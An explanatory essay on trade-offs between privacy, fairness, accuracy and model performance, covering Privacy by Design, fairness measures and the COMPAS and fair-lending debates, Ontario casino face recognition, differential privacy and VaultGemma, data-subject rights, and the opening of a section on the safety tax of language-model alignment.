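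A solution of this kind has to meet each minimum requirement, but it doesn't have to perform as well as possible on all of them. Cavoukian also describes a surveillance camera system that encrypts people's faces and stores them separately, so that only authorised people with a key can view them. An investigator with the key can still identify a suspect later, but a guard without it can't recognise a wanted man on the platform. Whether the camera reconciles privacy with security depends on how much security its owners require, and they can always remove the conflict by requiring less. Kuran lists several ways in which people lower their standards to escape a dilemma, some of which van den Hoven and colleagues regard as morally unacceptable.

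They also admit that invention can fail. Hunger is largely a problem of how food, income and land are distributed, so better crops alone will not end it. New technology also brings new conflicts. Nuclear power can reduce greenhouse gas emissions, but it leaves waste that future generations have to guard for thousands of years. The textbook *Applied ethics for responsible innovation* describes successive designs for smart electricity meters meant to save energy without revealing when people are at home. The first generation may not provide enough privacy or sustainability, the second may provide enough of only one, and the third ideally provides enough of both. Elsewhere, about medical data, the textbook says there is "no guarantee that this will always be possible".

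### Wilson's objection

Steve Wilson, an analyst at the technology research firm Constellation Research, thinks that the positive-sum principle misleads engineers. In *A critique of Privacy by Design* (2017), he calls it naive to say that designers can maximise privacy along with every other objective. Limits on collecting data conflict with the instinct of security staff to keep everything in case it proves useful. Limits on sharing data can make a system less convenient, because one program can't use data held by another. Above all, limits on using data rule out some ways of making money. Wilson wants engineers to know what they give up to protect privacy, since their profession consists of "resolving conflicting requirements in real world systems", but he doesn't want companies to trade privacy away lightly.

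His more fundamental point, made in Constellation Research's *How do security pros understand privacy?* (2017), is that "privacy at its heart is about restraint". It depends less on what a company does with personal information than on what it refrains from doing. If so, privacy itself requires giving up some functionality. A company that promises to use addresses only for deliveries can't keep that promise and also sell them to advertisers, even if it encrypts them.

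Wilson's description of the principle is a little unfair to Cavoukian where she qualifies it with "often" and "to the greatest extent possible". It better fits her 2012 guide, which states that respecting privacy should never impede the delivery of health care. A hospital that hides a patient's psychiatric history from most of its staff may well delay a doctor who needs it in an emergency. A good design can shorten the delay, for example by letting the doctor open the record at once and explain why afterwards, but that also lets a doctor open it out of curiosity.

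The baby monitor and the sale of addresses are different kinds of conflict. The parents' two aims were compatible and they only lacked a way to achieve both, whereas the company's two aims contradict each other, so it has to give one up. Cavoukian could say that selling the addresses was never legitimate, and she may be right, but the company still loses the money. Engineers should look hard for an invention in the first kind of case and, in the second, admit the loss early enough to change the business plan.

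Teams often can't tell at the start which kind they are dealing with. *Resolving Ethics Trade-offs in Implementing Responsible AI* (Sanderson, Schleiger and colleagues, 2024) proposes that they look for tensions early, decide how much each ethical aim matters, and record their reasons for any trade-off. Such a record would suit Wilson because it shows what was given up. It could also help Cavoukian's cause, because the next team can see which trade-offs were accepted for lack of a better design and check whether one now exists.

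## How much accuracy does fairness cost?

A team that records its trade-offs also needs to know how large they are. Estimates of the trade-off for fairness range from almost nothing to a 9% rise in violent crime, partly because researchers measured fairness in different ways.

### Three measures of fairness

Suppose a program predicts which defendants would commit another crime if a court released them before trial. Let *D* = 1 if the program flags a defendant as high risk, *Y* = 1 if the defendant would reoffend, and *G* be the defendant's group, for example their race. Most statistical measures of fairness compare one of these quantities across groups:

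- **Selection rate, P(*D* = 1 | *G*).** This is the share of the group that the program flags. Researchers call equal selection rates "statistical parity".
- **Error rates, P(*D* = 1 | *Y* = 0, *G*) and P(*D* = 0 | *Y* = 1, *G*).** The false-positive rate is the share of harmless people whom the program flags, and the false-negative rate is the share of reoffenders whom it misses. The share of reoffenders it catches is the true-positive rate, or recall.
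- **Precision, P(*Y* = 1 | *D* = 1, *G*).** This is the share of flagged people who would in fact reoffend.

In an invented example, half of group A would reoffend but only a fifth of group B. These shares are the groups' base rates.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Would reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Flagged correctly | 400 | 160 |
| Flagged wrongly | 100 | 40 |
| Precision | 80% | 80% |
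| True-positive rate | 80% | 80% |
| False-positive rate | 20% | 5% |

The program has the same precision and the same true-positive rate for both groups. But it wrongly flags one in five of the harmless people in group A and only one in 20 of those in group B. This follows from the base rates. If *p* is the base rate, *t* the true-positive rate and *v* the precision, then:

false-positive rate = *t* × (1 − *v*)/*v* × *p*/(1 − *p*)

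A precision of 0.8 means one false flag for every four correct ones, so the middle term is 1/4 for both groups. The last term is 1 for group A, which has as many reoffenders as harmless people, and 1/4 for group B. The false-positive rates are therefore 0.8 × 1/4 × 1 = 20% for group A and 0.8 × 1/4 × 1/4 = 5% for group B. Engineers could lower group A's rate to 5% by flagging fewer people, but at the same precision the program would catch 100 of the group's 500 reoffenders instead of 400.

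*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) used this relation to show that a program cannot equalise precision and both error rates across groups when base rates differ, unless it makes no mistakes. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proved a similar result for risk scores. A score is calibrated if people with the same score reoffend equally often, whatever their group. Except in special cases, a calibrated score cannot also have equal averages across groups both for people who reoffend and for people who do not.

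Such a conflict arose over COMPAS, a program that gives American defendants a risk score from 1 to 10. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, describe both sides, using data from Broward County, Florida. The program was unfair by one measure, because among defendants who did not reoffend, it labelled Black people as risky more than twice as often as white people. But it was fair by another, because 60% of the white defendants and 61% of the Black defendants with a score of seven reoffended.

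Calibration can also hide discrimination. In a hypothetical case from the same paper, a fifth of Black defendants and a fifth of white defendants would reoffend, and a court detains anyone whose risk score is at least 30%. The program gives Black defendants scores of 10%, 20% or 40%, but ignores all differences between white defendants and gives each of them 20%. Its scores are calibrated, yet the court detains some Black defendants and no white ones.

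### A cost in public safety

Corbett-Davies and colleagues also estimated what a court would lose by making its decisions fairer. They used records of 3,377 Black and white defendants in Broward County, which showed whether they were arrested for a violent crime within two years. To predict these arrests, they used a model they had trained without race data, because it was slightly more accurate than COMPAS. They assumed the court would detain 30% of defendants, and looked for the rule that would prevent the most violent crime.

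The best rule without a fairness constraint is to detain everyone above a single risk cutoff. In Broward County, this rule would detain 40% of Black defendants and 18% of white defendants. Among people who did not go on to commit a violent crime, it would detain 32% of Black defendants and 14% of white defendants. The researchers proved that the best way to equalise either pair of figures is to give each group its own cutoff. The court then has to detain some people below the single cutoff and release an equal number above it.

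| Constraint | Detainees whom the single cutoff would release | Estimated rise in violent crime by released defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Equal detention rates | 17% | 9% |
| Equal false-positive rates | 14% | 7% |
| Equal detention rates for people with similar numbers of past convictions | 10% | 4% |

The court would detain 300 of 1,000 defendants. If detention rates had to be equal, about 51 of those 300 would be in jail in place of 51 riskier people, who would be free.

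A constrained rule can't outperform the best unconstrained one, so some loss was almost certain, and the useful finding is how large it was. Equal base rates would not necessarily remove the loss, because two groups can have the same average risk while one has more people at high risk.

The researchers mention ways to reduce the harm without separate cutoffs. A court could collect more data to make fewer mistakes, raise the cutoff for everyone, or supervise risky defendants in the community instead of jailing them. The researchers' estimates leave out long-term effects and individual circumstances, such as whether a defendant is a child's only carer.

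### Four programmes where fairness cost little

Fairness reduced accuracy much less in Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani's *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy* (2020), which studied four programmes with too few resources to help everyone in need. Three were real projects with government agencies, and the fourth was a hypothetical service based on public data from DonorsChoose, a charity through which teachers raise money for their classrooms.

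| Place | What the model predicted | Length of the list | Groups compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johnson County, Kansas | Who, among people with a history of mental health needs, would return to jail | 500 | Race and ethnicity |
| San José, California | Which apartment buildings had serious safety violations | 500 | Richer and poorer neighbourhoods |
| El Salvador | Which students would drop out | 10,000 | Students much older than their classmates, and others |
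| DonorsChoose, United States | Which funding requests would fail | 1,000 | Richer and poorer schools |

The researchers wanted equal recall, meaning that each list would include the same share of the cases in need from every group. Before any adjustment, recall in Johnson County was about 50% higher for white people than for others, and the gap in El Salvador reached 250%.

To close these gaps, they ranked the members of each group by predicted risk and gave each group its own cutoff, without changing the list's total length. They chose the cutoffs using one period's data and tested them on data from a later period, as a real agency would have to.

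Recall became much more equal in all four settings. Precision changed by no more than one percentage point, and none of these changes was statistically significant. With only five to ten test periods in each setting, the researchers could have missed a small loss, but a loss that small would hardly matter to an agency.

A more complicated method, which chose the best model for each group separately, did not have higher precision and was less reliable for Hispanic people in Johnson County, who made up only about 11% of the population. A model can easily look better than it is when engineers judge it on a small group, and the noise that some privacy methods add to data can make this worse.

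### Why the estimates differ

Part of the difference comes from how the researchers report losses. Suppose a court detains 300 of 1,000 defendants, and 70 of the 700 it releases commit a violent crime. If that number rises by 9%, there are about six more offenders among those released. The detained group then contains six fewer people who would have reoffended, so its precision falls by six in 300, or two percentage points. The figure of 70 is made up, but the example shows that the loss in Broward County might look quite small on Rodolfa and colleagues' scale. It could still matter more, because six violent crimes are worse than six wasted offers of help.

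The loss of accuracy also depends on the fairness measure. If the program in the invented example had to flag 350 people in each group, at least 150 of those flagged in group B would not reoffend, because the group has only 200 reoffenders. Perfect predictions would therefore fail to meet equal selection rates here, but they would satisfy equal recall. Corbett-Davies and colleagues tested equal selection rates and equal false-positive rates, but not equal recall.

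Rodolfa and colleagues suggest that they lost little accuracy because help was scarce. El Salvador's list had room for about 3% of the students, whereas the court in the Florida study would detain 30% of defendants. When a list is short, many people just below the cutoff need help nearly as much as those just above it. On a list of 500, replacing 100 people who each have a 60% chance of needing help with 100 who each have a 58% chance would lose two correct choices on average, or 0.4 percentage points of precision.

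This explanation is plausible but untested. The researchers tried lists of different lengths in Johnson County and found no loss of precision at any of them, so they did not find the point at which fairness starts to reduce precision. They also expect larger losses where a model predicts much less accurately for one group than for another.

### When the records are wrong

Both studies measured accuracy against official records, which can be biased. If the police patrol minority neighbourhoods more heavily, they will arrest Black people more often than white people who commit the same crime. Corbett-Davies and colleagues think this is less of a problem for violent crime, because the racial mix of arrests roughly matches what victims and offenders report. The Johnson County model predicted jail bookings of any kind, which may be less reliable than records of violent-crime arrests.

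A fair model can look inaccurate simply because its predictions differ from a biased record, as with the recruiters who marked down older applicants. *Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research* (2021) gives the real example of redlining, in which American lenders denied loans to qualified Black applicants and deliberately marked them as likely defaulters.

*ABCFair* (2024) tests this argument directly, using school performance data with both biased and unbiased labels (the outcomes a model learns to predict). The researchers trained models on the biased labels. Fairer models were less accurate when scored on the biased labels but more accurate when scored on the unbiased ones. The methods that did best on the usual test, which uses biased labels, did worse on the unbiased ones. In *Don't Throw it Away!* (2022), which used artificial data, a fair model and an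 unfair one were about equally useful when judged by the true outcomes, although the fair one looked worse when judged by the biased labels.

These results support Blum and Stangl's theorem that a fairness rule can correct for biased data, but they come from only one real and one artificial dataset. *Fairness On The Ground* (2021) notes that fairness papers often acknowledge that labels may be biased but rarely measure the bias, and that correcting for it without reliable outcome data requires assumptions about each group. A company therefore cannot assume either that a measured loss of accuracy is real or that it only reflects biased data.

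### Searching for a fairer model

Rodolfa and colleagues' method treats people differently according to their group, which may be illegal where the group is a race. American law forbids lenders to base decisions on race or another protected characteristic, a practice called "disparate treatment". Corbett-Davies and colleagues note that courts would probably examine race-specific cutoffs for defendants very strictly. So treating individuals alike can conflict with equal results for groups, and the law may rule out the way of reducing a disparity that loses the least accuracy.

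The law has also restricted "disparate impact", where a neutral-looking practice disadvantages a group without sufficient justification. *Be Intentional About Fairness!* describes three steps in such a case. First, the plaintiff shows that the company gives groups opportunities at different rates. The company then argues that its business requires the practice. The plaintiff can still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative would serve the business as well.

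Such alternatives are likely to exist because many different models can be about equally accurate, which researchers call the Rashomon effect or model multiplicity. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2024) points out that such models often differ in their disparate impact, and that several American regulators had told firms to search for less discriminatory ones.

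In *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025) tested how much a search for fairer models can achieve. They repeatedly trained models on public data about incomes, jobs and mortgages, changing only random details such as which records each model learned from. The gap in selection rates between white people and others often varied by about 20 percentage points from the fairest model to the least fair, while accuracy usually varied by less than five points. Choosing the fairest model therefore reduced accuracy only slightly in most cases, but in one case it reduced accuracy by about five points.

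The researchers also worked out when a company can reasonably stop. If *u* is the smallest gap found so far and *q* is an upper limit on the chance that the next model will have a smaller one, then:

expected improvement from one more model ≤ *u* × *q*

At 95% confidence, the formula gives a *q* of about 11% after 60 models and 1% after 1,000. If the gap is 10 points, one more model would reduce it by at most 1.1 points on average after 60 models, or 0.1 points after 1,000. This limit is cautious because it assumes that a better model might have no gap. In the experiments, the actual improvement after about 60 models was hundredths of a percentage point per model.

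Each model cost a tiny fraction of a cent to train, but it learned from at most 3,000 records. Lenders may have millions, and with more data the models would probably differ less from one another and cost more to train. The stopping rule covers only repeated use of the same training procedure. A company can also find other models by changing the data or the type of model. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025), which uses mortgage lending as its example, recommends comparing types of model first.

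Companies can also widen the search by accepting slightly lower accuracy. *Be Intentional About Fairness!* finds that the number of acceptable models grows very quickly as the permitted loss of accuracy increases, and that deliberately looking for a fair model works much better than picking one at random. But with enough data, the average acceptable model is less accurate by the full amount permitted, so a company should be prepared to lose that much accuracy.

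Even a thorough search among accurate models can miss fairer decisions. In *Allocation Multiplicity* (2025), Jain, Wang and colleagues point out that a company with 10 jobs and 25 qualified applicants can fill them in more than 3.2 million equally good ways. In a healthcare case study, they found that sampling accurate models missed many of the less discriminatory choices. One reason is that biased data can lead every accurate model to rate the same qualified people as risky. In Johnson County, all the unadjusted models had significant racial gaps, so choosing the fairest of them would still have left a significant gap.

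### Where lenders stop

Lenders usually stop looking for fairer models well before they run out of models to try. *The Fair Lending Model* (Black, Bogen and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and others who worked on fair lending in the United States. Most described a simple search in which the lender removes one input at a time and retrains the model. Several thought this no longer worked for complex models. A few lenders trained thousands of models and chose the fairest one that performed within 1 or 2% of the best.

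Others accepted no loss. One interviewee complained that model builders would treat a change of a millionth in a standard performance score as meaningful. Another objected that lenders let a model's performance fall by 2.5 or 5% over time before retraining it, but would not accept a similar loss to reduce a disparity. Executives made the final decision and could reject a fairer model as too expensive.

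Fear of disparate treatment also limited the searches. Many lenders withheld data on race from the people who built their models, so a separate team tested for disparities. One engineer said the builders were told to change a model without seeing the test results that showed what was wrong. Outside mortgages, lenders generally don't have borrowers' own statements of their race, and many estimate it from surnames and addresses. Estimating race instead of collecting it protects some personal information but makes the fairness tests less accurate.

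The interviews do not represent all lenders and took place before federal policy changed. Interviewees said that inspections by regulators did more than private lawsuits to make lenders test their models. Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB’s Final Rule* (2026) reports that the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has since decided to stop using disparate impact under the main law on equal access to credit. The rule took effect on 21 July 2026, but courts may not accept the bureau's reading of the law, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026). Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026) reports that two organisations sued over the change in October. Lenders now have less reason to search unless a state requires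 it.

New Jersey has adopted its own disparate-impact rule, and the Mortgage Bankers Association has sued to block it, arguing that the rule pushes lenders towards decisions based on race (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). Some of Black and colleagues' interviewees had reduced this conflict by using data on race only to compare models after training. The lawyers at one firm had approved the method.

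## How much performance does privacy cost?

Privacy can make a system worse at its main task, as well as harder to test for bias. The Privacy by Design movement measured the loss in performance for the face-recognition system in Ontario's casinos, one of Cavoukian's main examples of privacy without any sacrifice.

### Face recognition at the casino door

The Ontario Lottery and Gaming Corporation (OLG) keeps a list of self-excluded gamblers, who have asked casinos to turn them away. By January 2011 the list had more than 12,000 names, too many for guards to remember. Over about ten years, nine people had sued OLG, which had settled the cases for a total of $1.5 million, according to ITBusiness.ca's *Ontario has new method to keep problem gamblers out of gaming sites*.

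An ordinary face-recognition system might store a template of each face, which is a list of numbers describing it, together with the person's name. A thief who copied the database would then know who the problem gamblers were. Biometric encryption hides the connection between the face and the name. Cavoukian and colleagues (2013), in *Biometric Encryption*, describe how OLG's system does this:

1. When someone joins the list, the system stores a template without a name and keeps the personal details in a separate record.
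2. It locks the key to that record using a second, different set of measurements of the same face.
3. At the entrance, a camera compares each visitor with the nameless templates.
4. If one matches, the system tries to release the key using the visitor's live face. If this works, the record opens and a member of staff makes the final decision.

The developers tested the system at OLG's Woodbine site on members of the public and a control group that stood in for self-excluded gamblers. The table converts their percentages into numbers of people.

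| | Without encryption | With encryption |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly identified, per 100 people on the list | 91 | 90 |
| False alarms, per 10,000 other visitors | About 100 | About 50 to 70 |

False alarms fell because a stranger who happened to match a template set off an alarm only if they also unlocked the key. Some people on the list probably failed this second step too, which would explain the lost percentage point. Ken Anderson, Ontario's assistant privacy commissioner, called the result a "triple-win" for privacy, security and accuracy in *Excuse Me* (2011), a presentation to other privacy officers.

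The result is good, but "triple-win" is a little generous, since the camera misses one more gambler in 100. An ordinary system could also reduce false alarms by requiring a closer match, so the fairest comparison would set both versions to be equally strict. The figures come from the commissioner's office and its partners, who wanted the project to succeed. Real gamblers may also try harder than a control group to hide their faces.

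The designers of OLG's system gave up functions that a casino might want, although Cavoukian said when OLG announced it in November 2010 that it protected privacy "without compromising any functionality, security or performance". According to Anderson's slides, the system detects only self-excluded people, "not cheaters or organized crime". It scans everyone who enters (IAPP's *Cavoukian lauds casino facial recognition plan*, 2011), but OLG said that it automatically deletes the image of anyone who is not on the self-exclusion list (IAPP's *OLG says gambling program will protect privacy*, 2011). Nobody can therefore use the system later to find out who visited on a particular night.

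OLG had chosen this narrow purpose in advance, so by Cavoukian's standard the system kept all its legitimate functions. The casinos also had ordinary surveillance cameras, which staff, the police and regulators monitor, according to a privacy policy from the casino operator MGE (2020). The missing functions are therefore less of a loss, but the encryption protects visitors from only one of the systems recording them.

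The encryption did not protect every copy of the list either. In 2016 a hacker broke into the computers of Casino Rama, an Ontario casino, after employees clicked on a link in a fake email. The affected servers held files with the names, addresses and birth dates of self-excluded gamblers. Ontario IPC's *Privacy Complaint PR16-40* (2019), the commissioner's report on the attack, says that OLG and the casino's operator could not determine whether the hacker had taken these files. The commissioner also found that OLG had not adequately supervised the operator's security. The encryption had not failed, because these were audit files with no facial data, but they contained the information it was supposed to hide.

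MGE's policy shows that casinos still used face recognition for self-exclusion in 2020. In 2026 OLG asked software companies for information about a possible replacement. Biometric Update's *Tender* reports that the new platform could work with the current face-recognition systems or be a "next-generation" product. Companies had to explain how accurate their systems are in real casinos and how they test for bias. The article mentions the security of biometric data but not biometric encryption, so it is unclear whether the casinos still use biometric encryption. The planned programme also covers "banned players", which may go beyond the original purpose.

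### A limit on what data can reveal

Biometric encryption stops people from opening a record. But a published statistic or a trained model can reveal something about a person even if nobody sees the original data. Differential privacy limits this leak by adding random noise, so that the result would be almost as likely without that person's record.

Let *D* and *D*′ be two datasets that differ in one record, *M* a procedure that uses randomness, and *S* any set of possible results. As Wang, Bu and Zhang (2026) state the definition in *Towards Hyperparameter Transfer for Differentially Private Optimization*, the procedure is differentially private if:

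Pr[*M*(*D*) in *S*] ≤ exp(*ε*) × Pr[*M*(*D*′) in *S*] + *δ*

A smaller *ε* (epsilon) means stronger privacy. At an epsilon of 0.1, one person's record can make a result at most about 1.1 times as likely. The limit rises to about 7 times at an epsilon of 2 and almost 150 times at 5. The other number, *δ*, is a tiny allowance for exceeding the limit.

Suppose a hospital wants to publish how many patients have a certain disease. Adding or removing one patient changes the count by at most 1. The standard method adds a random number from a Laplace distribution centered at zero, with a standard deviation of √2/*ε*. When *ε* is 0.1, the standard deviation is about 14.

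If 10,000 patients have the disease, an error of 14 is about 0.14% and would rarely matter. If only 20 have it, the typical error is 70% of the true figure. More than a third of the time, the noise would change the count by over 10, and about one time in 15 the hospital would get a number below zero. The hospital could choose an epsilon of 1, which reduces the standard deviation to 1.4 but weakens the privacy guarantee. Publishing more counts about the same patients also weakens it, because each count uses part of the total privacy budget.

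### Clipping and noise in training

Training a model usually means showing it a batch of examples and calculating a gradient for each one. The gradient is a list of numbers that says how to change the model's parameters to reduce its error on that example. Private training makes two changes. It shortens, or "clips", any gradient longer than a limit *C*, so that no example can have too much influence, and then adds noise to the total. With *B* examples in a batch, the model moves according to:

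(1/*B*) × [sum of *g*ᵢ × min(1, *C*/‖*g*ᵢ‖) + noise]

Here *g*ᵢ is the gradient of example *i* and ‖*g*ᵢ‖ is its length. If *C* is 1, a gradient of length 4 shrinks to length 1, while one of length 0.5 stays the same. The noise has a standard deviation of *σC*, and engineers choose *σ*. Dividing by *B* reduces the effect of the noise in larger batches.

In *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy–Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD*, Ertan and van Dijk (2026) proved that, for a single pass through the data with *M* updates, the noise level *σ* must be at least 1/√(2 ln *M*) to rule out a certain amount of leakage. For 1,000 updates, the minimum is about 0.27. Below this, an attacker trying to tell whether the data included a particular record could be right at least 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A million updates would lower the minimum only to 0.19. In their experiments,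 even noise at these levels reduced accuracy substantially.

The proof assumes an attacker who sees every noisy update during training, and so has much more information than someone who can only query the finished model. Ertan and van Dijk therefore attribute the conflict to the standard definition of privacy rather than to the training method.

### What private language models lose

In September 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a language model with a billion parameters. It was then the largest open model trained from the start with differential privacy, at an epsilon of at most 2. The technical report, *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025), compares it with two models trained without this protection.

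| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 (1 billion parameters) | GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy science questions | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
| Choosing how a description continues | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |
| Questions about social situations | 46.2% | 49.3% | No figure |
| Trivia | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |

In Google's announcement of VaultGemma, Sinha and McKenna (2025) say that private training now produces models about as useful as ordinary ones from roughly five years earlier. They expect further research to narrow the gap. Privacy also made training require more computation, because the best results came from a small model and huge batches. VaultGemma trained on about 518,000 pieces of text at each of its 100,000 steps, equivalent to four passes through its 13 trillion training tokens.

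Gemma 3 is a newer model with a different training method, so privacy may not explain the whole difference. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues, 2026) also compares VaultGemma with Gemma 2, which was trained on the same mixture of text but has about twice as many parameters. The models wrote encyclopedia articles, and a program checked each claim against Wikipedia. On science topics, Wikipedia supported 50.3% of Gemma 2's claims and 39.5% of VaultGemma's. GPT-2 scored 39.1%, although the Wikipedia articles did not exist when it was trained. VaultGemma did better than GPT-2 on articles about AI, scoring 43.2% to GPT-2's 27.7%.

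The privacy guarantee leads to this loss of facts, because a private model should behave almost as if it had never seen a fact that appears in only one piece of training text. In another experiment, Ramesh and colleagues taught GPT-2 invented facts, such as the capitals of fictional places. Without noise, the model learned facts that appeared once in each of 15 passes through the data. At an epsilon of 30, a fact had to appear 60 times in each pass, and at an epsilon of 13 or below the model learned none of the facts, even with 60 appearances per pass.

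The noise that protects privacy makes a model less certain about the next word, so wrong words become more likely and the model may state something false rather than just omit what it failed to learn. In a hospital, a private model that gives false information about a treatment could harm the patients whose records it protects. Both a claim-checking program and human judges found more unsupported statements in a privately fine-tuned model's text, although the program agreed only partly with the judges.

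Developers can instead start with an ordinary model and use private training only to fine-tune it on sensitive data. Noor, Lyu and Jiang tested this in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026). They put 800 email addresses and phone numbers in the training data, each between one and 50 times, then gave the models the text before each one to see whether they would fill in the rest. After ordinary fine-tuning, Llama 3.2 reproduced 95% of the details that had appeared 20 times. After private fine-tuning with an epsilon of 5, none of the four models reproduced any of the details in a total of 9,600 attempts.

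The models also learned to sort news stories by topic and to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Private fine-tuning made them much less accurate at both.

| Model | News topics, ordinary | News topics, private | Sentence pairs, ordinary | Sentence pairs, private |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (1B) | 89.9% | 77.8% | 78.8% | 47.4% |
| Gemma 2 (2B) | 90.1% | 83.3% | 86.5% | 73.8% |
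| Gemma 3 (1B) | 89.6% | 74.7% | 74.6% | 58.0% |
| VaultGemma (1B) | 88.7% | 47.8% | 54.1% | 32.4% |

VaultGemma did no better on the sentence pairs than guessing, which would get about a third of them right, so it learned nothing useful about them. But the experiment probably exaggerates how much performance must be lost to privacy. To make the comparison fair, the researchers used the same settings for private and ordinary training, including batches of only 64 examples, and private training needs much larger batches.

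Clipping the gradients without adding noise hardly reduced accuracy, and sometimes improved it. It also made Llama and Gemma 2 leak less when details appeared only a few times, but Llama still leaked every detail that was repeated 50 times. Clipping alone is therefore no substitute for clipping with noise. A very strict epsilon may not be worth the lost performance either, since the attacks recovered nothing at epsilon values of 8, 5 or 3. A stronger attack might still find a difference between them.

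Even a strong privacy guarantee does not cover all personal information. Google found no memorised text in VaultGemma when it tested about a million samples of training data. Diwan, Wang and Alabi's *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model* tested passages that appear at least five times in a large public collection of text. VaultGemma completed 7.6% of them word for word, compared with 10.9% for Gemma 2. This result is consistent with Google's guarantee, which covers a single sequence of 1,024 tokens and treats repeated text as separate sequences. However, someone whose phone number appears on many websites gets much less protection than the word "private" suggests.

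Privacy protection reduces performance far less when a model needs to learn only a little from the sensitive data. *Differentially Private Mixing of Public Datasets Improves Private Learning* (2026) describes a system that uses private records to set the proportion of each public dataset in pretraining. At an epsilon of 1, it did about as well as a version that set the proportions without privacy protection, although both versions later used private fine-tuning. This is probably because a few proportions depend on the data as a whole, like the hospital's count of 10,000, while a rare fact may depend on one document.

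### Do small groups lose more?

An average loss of accuracy can hide a much larger loss for a minority. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, trained a model to read handwritten digits after reducing the number of 8s in the training data from 5,851 to 500. Adding differential privacy lowered the model's accuracy on 8s from 97% to 77%, but on 2s only from 99% to 98%.

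A batch of 256 images contained two or three 8s. Because the model had learned them less well, their gradients were larger and clipping reduced them more. Clipping alone lowered accuracy on the 8s to 93%, and adding noise as well caused most of the remaining loss. A private model that classified faces by gender also lost more accuracy on darker-skinned faces, which made up 500 of its 30,000 training images.

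Later work found that minority groups do not always lose more accuracy under private training. *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (2020) reports two datasets in which the minority did not consistently lose more. *Unlocking Accuracy and Fairness in Differentially Private Image Classification* (2023) describes private models, some of them for medical images, that were almost as accurate as ordinary ones and did not have systematically larger gaps between groups. It attributes the earlier gaps to poor private models rather than to privacy itself. If so, better training could reduce both the average loss of accuracy and the unfairness. It would not help with a very small group, whose data may be too sparse for any method to separate from the noise.

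Groups that lose accuracy can also have weaker privacy. *Individual Privacy Accounting for Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2022) calculated a separate epsilon for each person in a set of face photographs. The racial group with the lowest accuracy had an average epsilon 35% higher than the group with the highest accuracy, so its members had weaker privacy protection.

### When people cannot find their own data

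Two aims of privacy, keeping personal data confidential and giving people control over it, can also conflict. Veale, Binns and Ausloos (2018) draw this distinction in *When data protection by design and data subject rights clash*. European law requires data protection by design, but it also lets people ask to see their data, demand its deletion or object to its use. An organisation cannot meet these requests if it cannot tell whose data it has.

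In late 2016, Transport for London collected over 500 million Wi-Fi signals from phones at 54 stations to study how passengers moved around. Each phone sends out an address that identifies it. Transport for London turned these addresses into codes using a secret string of letters that somebody had typed at random without looking. It destroyed the string when the trial ended, so it could no longer work out which code belonged to a passenger who asked for their data.

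A determined outsider might still have identified passengers, because each phone generally kept the same code for the whole month, and knowing where someone was at four different times is enough to single out most people in data of this kind. Wrong guesses matter less to an attacker than to Transport for London, which would violate a passenger's privacy by sending their movements to another passenger. Changing the secret string every day would have protected passengers better, but analysts could not then have followed changes in a passenger's behaviour from one day to the next.

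Some phones change their device address at random to protect their owners. This makes tracking harder, but it also stops tracking opt-out lists from working, because those lists identify phones by their address.

Veale asked Apple for the recordings that its voice assistant, Siri, had made of him, and Apple refused, citing privacy by design. It stored recordings under a random identifier instead of the customer's name, and said it had not built a tool to search for them. But it kept the recordings with that identifier for six months, and its servers also held details such as users' contacts and family relationships, from which an outsider could often identify them. Google let people search and manage their recordings through their accounts, but anyone who breaks into such an account can probably hear the recordings too.

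The casino system mostly avoids this problem by deleting visitors' images, so they have nothing to ask about. An organisation that needs to keep data has a harder choice, and Veale and colleagues want it to explain publicly what it gave up. They also suggest building separate systems to handle requests. Apple, for example, could have let users see the random identifier on their own phones and include it in a request, without attaching their names to the recordings. Transport for London would have found this harder, because passengers would have had to prove which phone they were carrying, and some phones had changed their addresses during the trial.

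## What does a language model lose when it is trained to be safe?

Safety training changes how a language model responds but leaves most of its knowledge in place, unlike private training, which keeps a model from learning rare facts. For example, safety training can teach a model to refuse to help build a bomb. It can also make the model worse at harmless work such as mathematics, a loss developers call the safety tax or alignment tax.

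Researchers measure the tax by giving a model the same harmless tests before and after safety training. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, define it for reasoning tasks:

safety tax = max(0, score before − score after)

If safety training lowers a model's score from 70 to 65, the alignment tax is five points. If the score rises, the tax is zero. This figure covers only the abilities tested, so a model that has become much worse at translation can appear to have no tax if all the tests are in mathematics.

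*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) traces the study of this loss to a 2021 paper by Askell and others at Anthropic. OpenAI measured it in 2022 with InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. It had trained GPT-3 on people's judgments of its answers so that the model would follow instructions and write less false or offensive text. The resulting model did worse than GPT-3 on several standard tests of reading and translation. Mixing some of the original pretraining data into the new training recovered part of the loss, but the model still scored below GPT-3 on some tests.

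### A thousand refusals

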